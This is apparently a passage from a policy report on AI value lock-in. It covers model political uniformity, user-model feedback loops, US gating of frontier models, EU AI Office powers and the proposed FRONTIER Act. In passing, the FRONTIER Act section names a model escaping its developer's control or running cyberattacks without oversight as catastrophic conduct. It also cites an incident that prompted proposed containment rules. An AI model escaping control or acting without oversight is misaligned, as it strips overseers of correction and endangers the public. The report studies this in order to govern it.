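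*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss parliament on a policy questionnaire. A model's country of origin did not predict its position. The leading models of different families agreed with one another 92.3 per cent of the time by the paper's measure, compared with 88.6 per cent for politicians within the same party.

The models differed much more when Barmettler asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 97.9 per cent of cases and xAI's Grok in 60.4 per cent, though some models may have learned the results in training. Grok voted yes only three times and a model from the French company Mistral eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. An adviser that opposes nearly every change would help preserve existing arrangements.

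### Similar outputs across models

Models may also narrow the range of ideas that people meet in ordinary writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from every model they tested for *Artificial Hivemind*, which reports 25 models in detail. The average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The similarity was 0.81 between models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, which used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary range of iPhone cases. The paper suggests that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but the companies do not disclose enough to check this.

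A high similarity score can be misleading, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, the main threshold for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity is real. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also give similar answers to one another. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river, which many human writers would also have chosen.

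Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety just by changing the prompt. Users can therefore override much of the uniformity, but those who never ask for alternatives still get the default. Similar metaphors are also weak evidence of similar moral values.

### Feedback between models and their users

Uniformity would matter more for lock-in if it reinforced itself. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them with authority and then learns them again. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persistent in a population, a weaker condition than the one in *AGI and Lock-in*.

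In their mathematical model, *n* users each gather evidence about an unknown quantity and tell an AI system what they believe. The AI gives each user's view a weight *a*, and each user gives the AI's combined answer a weight *b*. The users wrongly treat that answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI ends up with *na* units, and it passes *nab* units back to each user.

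If *nab* is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a false answer. If *nab* is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, *nab* is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI authority on four controversial topics. Opinions ended up near one extreme each time. But a single small OpenAI model played all the people and the authority, so the model's own tendencies may have influenced the result.

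Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in more than 800,000 real ChatGPT conversations involving about 167,000 people over a year. After each of the three OpenAI model updates they could study, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster or rise more slowly, although one result depended on the measure. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant. With the GPT-3.5 models, variety rose over the full year. Qiu and colleagues do not know why the changes occurred and call the evidence preliminary. A stronger test would assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for months.

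Under the formula, separate national models might help. Suppose 100 users share one model and *nab* is 2, so they lock in a false belief. If they divide equally among four models and the weights stay the same, each group has an *nab* of 0.5 and avoids lock-in. But a model with fewer users may give each of them more weight. If *a* becomes four times as large, *nab* returns to 2 in every group. The groups would then probably settle on four different errors, which people could at least compare. Even this advantage would shrink if the four developers trained their models on one another's outputs.

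### How export can spread one set of values further than a gate

A model sold worldwide influences more people than one a government keeps at home. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that hundreds of millions of people now ask AI about careers, illness and family conflicts. If the AI's advice favours individual choice over family duty, it may draw people in more collectivist societies away from their own norms. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), French senators fear that American dominance of AI could strengthen the "cultural hegemony of the United States".

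By this reasoning, the US programme to export complete AI systems could spread American values further than the June order on Fable and Mythos did. People who fear that one country's values will become universal have reason to worry about successful exports as well as gating.

The argument assumes that models change their users' values and that the changes last. Tao and colleagues cite research in which writing with a language model affected people's opinions in the short term. That makes gradual influence plausible, but evidence that models change a whole country's values over many years is much weaker. People can also reject advice that seems foreign to them, and some may learn about unfamiliar moral views from a model that presents several.

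National gating would not automatically give people more varied models. Many excluded users would switch to Chinese open-weight models, which already have a large share of the market. If Haslett and colleagues are right, those users would find much the same personal morality as in American models, but different treatment of Chinese politics. Prolonged gating might have a larger effect if the similarity comes partly from foreign developers training on American models' outputs, because they would have fewer of those outputs to use.

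Developers who set out to build a different model have had some success. Three of the clearest outliers in Buyl and colleagues' results were Jais and Silma, built mainly for Arabic speakers, and Teuken, which a German-led project designed to reflect European values. All three had 30 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the frontier models of their time. A country that builds its own model to get different values may therefore have to accept weaker abilities.

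Models with different values are not always more tolerant. Models from Arab countries were relatively negative about political figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. If gating pushed more governments to build their own models, it could increase diversity between countries while narrowing the range of views available to people within some of them.

### Uniform opinion or unequal control

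With cultural prompting, GPT-4o answered almost like an average Jordanian, but Jordanians still had no say over the model. OpenAI could change its values or withdraw it, and the US government could order the company to block access in Jordan. If a Jordanian ministry instead downloaded an open-weight model with a strong Western lean, the model's first answers would suit Jordan badly, but the ministry could retrain it, and nobody abroad could switch it off.

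Uniform opinion is easier to reverse than unequal control over AI models. Most societies accepted slavery for much of history, but abolitionists could still organise, publish and persuade because no institution could stop them everywhere. If everyone today held the same mistaken view, a later generation or an independently trained model might still challenge it, since agreement alone gives no one the power to suppress dissent. Whoever controlled all the strongest models could prevent such challenges by retraining the models and cutting off critics, and could make opinion uniform even in a world that began with many different views.

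Uniformity could still cause lock-in without a ruler to impose it. MacAskill's definition of lock-in includes cases where people could change course but never want to. If each generation of models learned from text that earlier models had written, and everyone relied on them for moral advice, people might stop encountering the arguments that would change their minds. For this to happen, people would probably have to depend on AI far more than the evidence shows ChatGPT users do.

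The two dangers are worst together. Officials, judges and foreign governments with different values might restrain a leader who controls the strongest AI, but much less so if they all took advice from the same model. Outputs that reflect plural values therefore have some political value, even when they give no one outside the company any control over the model. They cannot replace outside control, because whoever controls the model can remove that pluralism.

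### When open weights and public input help

Open weights let other people change a model's values without asking its developer. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users were increasingly making their own versions instead of only running the originals. But Gomes also distinguishes running a foreign model cheaply from being able to adapt it to local languages, laws and institutions, which takes specialists, suitable data and some computing power.

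The adaptation also has to change more than the wording. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a remedy because cultural prompting leaves part of the Western default in place. Developers of a local version would need to test it on realistic decisions as well as questionnaires, since Barmettler found that the two can give different results. Even a carefully adapted model does little for pluralism if nearly everyone in the country keeps using the imported default.

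Who can modify a model matters as much as whether anyone can. If only a country's government has the chips to retrain a large model, open weights move control from a foreign company to that government. This reduces the influence of the company's home country, but it may not help minorities. Smaller models that universities, religious groups and newspapers can adapt would spread control more widely. But criminals can also remove the safeguards from open models, so the case for open weights is weakest for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

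Public input would let people influence a model they cannot retrain. Gabriel sees voting as a source of legitimacy, because people would have actively endorsed the principles a model follows. But the result can depend on the voting rules. One vote per person could produce a very different model from one vote per state, because India and China together have about 35 per cent of the world's population but only 2 of the 193 seats in the United Nations.

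Even a fair count can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three draft principles, A, B and C:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the organiser holds a vote between two principles and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A company that controls the order of the votes could therefore get the result it wants and still truthfully report that the public chose it.

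For public input to reduce the risk of lock-in, someone other than the developer should run the process, and people in excluded countries should take part. The result also has to bind the developer, and people must be able to revise it regularly. Otherwise the developer can ignore the result, or keep an old one after opinions have changed. Open weights can make the result easier to enforce, because a developer has more reason to respect foreign customers' votes if those customers could switch to a model they run themselves.

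## Whether a gate can be temporary and accountable

Toner and the Stimson Center can accept a short restriction on the strongest models, but not a lasting one. Their position depends on officials lifting the restriction once it has served its purpose, or on someone being able to make them. Anyone who doubts both has a reason to oppose even a gate that would do good at first.

### Why restrictions outlast their reasons

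American emergency powers show how a temporary measure becomes routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. When the statute behind export controls lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force, and presidents renewed it every year until Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018. Commerce relied on that statute and those regulations for the June order on Fable and Mythos.

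The 1976 act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress rarely did. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress can end an emergency only through a resolution that the president may veto, so ending one against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

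Secrecy makes a restriction harder to remove because outsiders cannot show that the danger has passed, or even that the restriction exists. Congress passed Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act weeks after the September 2001 attacks. It let the government obtain business records and was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it. Most of the public learned only from a 2013 leak that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

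Officials also have personal reasons to keep a restriction. People will blame them if they lift it and an attack follows, but hardly anyone will notice the research or security repairs it keeps excluded users from doing. Officials may not need a formal restriction to delay a model. Leicht expects that once the NSA gets each new model first, for about four weeks, officials will test slowly and delay releases that they would not openly forbid.

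Some companies gain from restrictions too. American institutions, for example, regained access to Mythos 5 before their foreign competitors. The government may also acquire a financial interest. According to RUSI, Trump has favoured buying stakes in AI companies, similar to the 10 per cent stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A government that owned part of one developer would profit from rules that held back the others.

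### What governments have reversed

Restrictions do not always last. Presidents have let dozens of national emergencies end. Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records under section 215 in 2015, and the provision lapsed in 2020. The government also dropped most of its controls on encryption. In AI, it dropped the Diffusion Framework, the June order and, reportedly, its objection to British testing.

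Most of these restrictions were public and burdened people who could contest them, such as software companies in the 1990s and Anthropic's customers in June. The phone-records programme ran for years in secret, but Congress narrowed it two years after the leak. American nuclear secrecy law, by contrast, has lasted eighty years. These are only a few cases, and the change of president explains the end of the Diffusion Framework at least as well as any lobbying. Still, they suggest that a secret list of approved customers would be much harder to remove than the June order was.

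A government can also lift a restriction but keep the power to reimpose it. Commerce withdrew the June order within three weeks but did not withdraw its interpretation of export law, so it could send another letter at any time.

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, written while the order was in force, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the government, not companies, will now decide whether a model is too dangerous. He compares American control over access to models with China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. A state can open or close each of these chokepoints as it likes. The power to close access matters more for lock-in than one brief closure, because a later government could use the same power when AI is far more capable.

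### Criteria, appeals and oversight in the American review

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it. Executive Order 14409 is clear only on the first question, leaving the decision to the NSA's director. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat two similar models alike.

Keeping part of such a test secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on published tasks, and some tasks might teach attackers new methods. But without revealing any tasks, officials could still publish the kinds of ability that count, the level that triggers a review and the names of the people responsible. The general framework for the arrangement, which Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system, was still unpublished in October.

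A developer that disagrees with the government has little to appeal against. The review is voluntary, so a delay may never become a decision that a court could examine. Orders under export law are easier to identify but still hard to challenge, because the 2018 statute exempts them from most of the general rules on court review of agency decisions. A challenger has to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, as Legion LegalTech did in June. Foreign customers are in an even weaker position because they take no part in the talks between the developer and the government.

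The June order also had little oversight, with no interagency review beforehand and no stated condition for lifting the controls. Froman attributes such improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal law on AI. Officials instead use export controls and supply-chain designations, and companies cannot predict what officials will do next. A civilian body, CAISI, did take part in the testing, and Commerce lifted the order after a technical fix, but no rule requires officials to do the same next time.

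### The published powers of the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act publicly sets out the powers of the European Commission's AI Office. Articles 91 and 92 let the office demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and appoint independent experts to do so. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and the EU's courts can review its decisions.

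Published powers can still be vague or hard to use. The EU's Code of Practice for these models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase. According to RUSI, developers are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A voluntary partner such as CAISI may therefore see more of a model than a regulator does, but only while the developer agrees.

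The two systems also have different purposes. The American order lets one government see a model first, while the EU's powers enforce rules on models sold in Europe. If the Commission withdrew a model, people elsewhere could still use it. European law offers no remedy to a company in India that loses access because of a decision in Washington, and it cannot make an American developer keep serving Europe.

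### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would replace some of this improvisation with published rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

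The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. Its evaluators would see unredacted records and report to the government and the developer at least every six months, and the developer would publish a redacted version. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this design because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so the evaluators can change their methods as models change.

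The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, in stages:

- The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
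- To continue the restriction, the secretary issues a final order with written findings. It lapses after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times on new findings.
- Congress receives a copy of every order and renewal within three days. The secretary publishes final orders and renewals, with redactions.
- A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one.

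The secretary would need at least four written findings to restrict a model for a year. In June, these rules would have required Lutnick to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and notify Congress. But all 18 days of the restriction would have fallen within the provisional period, when courts generally could not intervene. The bill therefore protects companies much better against a long restriction than against a sudden one.

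The FRONTIER Act's procedure would do little for people abroad. An order could apply to "categories of persons", so the secretary could exclude foreigners, as Lutnick did. Only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk. The Act makes the procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of that risk, but officials could still use export law for other reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext.

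Commerce could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. This would stop officials from gradually extending their powers to smaller developers. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them under the rules.

The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Rep. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, presents uniform rules as an advantage in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Uniform rules would also remove one independent source of regulation, though state attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

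The bill is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, in response to the Hugging Face incident. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as essentially shut.

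*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's chair said in September that the bill would no longer advance. Its sponsors have since released a revised outline, in which a Senate-confirmed official would lead an Office of AI Security inside Commerce, whereas the July text would have the secretary appoint the official in charge. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both houses, and Frank Pallone is expected to chair the committee, but Trump could still veto the bill.

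Leicht would rather have a flawed law soon than a better one later. When Congress acts during a crisis, as it did with the PATRIOT Act, it tends to give the executive more power instead of setting limits.

### What each safeguard prevents

The table lists six safeguards and how a government that wanted to keep its gate could get round each of them.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | How a determined government could get round it |
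|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Officials singling out one company or changing the test unseen | Restrict the model under another law |
| Expiry dates | A restriction surviving because nobody reviews it | Renew it repeatedly |
| Access guarantees for allies | An overnight loss of service | Break the promise, if the weights are on its own territory |
| Court review | Restrictions that lack evidence or legal authority | Withdraw an order before judges rule, then issue a similar one |
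| Outside evaluators | Officials becoming the only people who understand the risks | Revoke their licences or classify their results |
| Separation between agencies | One agency identifying the danger, setting the rule and granting the exceptions | Have the president give all of them the same instructions |

An expiry date works much better if someone other than the person using the power has to approve a renewal. Presidents renew national emergencies themselves, and some have lasted for decades. Section 215 ended because Congress had to vote to extend it and did not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary who issued an order would also decide whether to renew it. Requiring Congress to approve any restriction longer than six months would be a stronger limit, though members might approve renewals out of habit or fear.

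The United States could guarantee its allies 90 days' notice before cutting off their access, and give their security institutes each model at the same time as American testers. It could still withdraw access, but the notice would give a hospital time to move its work to another model. It would need an exception for real emergencies, which it could abuse.

Separating agencies is most useful when it gives more than one of them access to the facts. Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved because Congress can oversee them more easily than intelligence services. One possible model for investigating incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but cannot regulate anyone. Leicht also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, including those on joint projects between developers and the government.

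Outside evaluators can weaken an agency's claim that it alone has the necessary expertise. After the Hugging Face incident, two independent organisations, Redwood Research and METR, were asked to work out what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If such groups become better at testing models than the NSA, officials will find it harder to justify taking over the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the evaluators would depend on Commerce for their licences and on developers for their fees, so both could pressure them.

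Leicht admits that none of these measures would stop a government set on overriding them, but thinks many officials would be glad to leave the job to someone else. Modest safeguards may be enough for a government with such officials. Published thresholds and separate agencies offer little protection against a more determined government, because both depend on the executive following its own rules. Courts and Congress are independent of the executive, but courts often defer to it on national security, and the president's party may control Congress.

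The safeguards that are hardest for a state to override put something beyond its physical reach. Allies could hold copies of the weights in their own data centres, or maintain their own developers who can build comparable models. These measures also weaken the gate, because each extra copy could be stolen and each extra developer could be careless. A state therefore cannot keep full control of a dangerous model and also fully protect its allies from its own future governments.

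### How long a gate is worth keeping

An example with invented numbers shows why the expiry date matters. Suppose a gate cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 1.0 percentage point in its first year, and this benefit halves each year as others catch up. Suppose the gate also raises the risk that the country behind it entrenches its own power, by 0.1 points in the first year, 0.2 in the second, and so on.

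Let *w* be how bad entrenchment is compared with a catastrophe. The net benefit in year *t*, in percentage points of catastrophe risk, is

(1/2)^(*t* − 1) − *w* × 0.1*t*.

| Year | Catastrophe risk avoided | Entrenchment risk added | Net benefit if equally bad (*w* = 1) | Net benefit if entrenchment is three times as bad (*w* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
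| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.4 | −0.275 | −1.075 |

Keeping the gate is no longer worthwhile after year two if the two losses are equally bad (*w* = 1), or after year one if entrenchment is three times as bad (*w* = 3). Keeping it too long can also cancel out its earlier benefits. The gate has done more harm than good overall by the end of year three if *w* = 3, but not until year six if *w* = 1.

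The gate would have a net benefit for longer if officials extended it to every new generation of models. If this restored the benefit to 1.0 each year while the entrenchment risk kept rising, the net benefit would fall to zero in year ten with *w* = 1, and would turn negative after year three with *w* = 3. Officials could make a reasonable case for each extension, even as the total risk of entrenchment grew.

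So far the example leaves out the main argument for a democratic lead, that it might stop an authoritarian rival from locking in its own rule. Suppose the gate cuts that risk by *R* points a year, and that lock-in by the rival is as bad as entrenchment by the gating country. The net benefit becomes

(1/2)^(*t* − 1) − *w*(0.1*t* − *R*).

With *R* = 0.3 and *w* = 3, the result for year two changes from −0.1 to +0.8, and the gate is worth keeping for three years instead of one. With *w* = 1, it is worth keeping for four years instead of two. Someone who thinks the rival's lock-in would be worse than the gating country's would keep the gate even longer.

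But *R* could also be negative. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival that fears a monopoly may speed up or turn to sabotage. If the gate made the rival's lock-in 0.3 points more likely each year, *R* would be −0.3, and with *w* = 3 the gate would not be worthwhile even in its first year. Nobody has measured *R* for any real restriction. It was probably close to zero for the June order, because the order was brief and did not limit the models that Chinese companies were building themselves.
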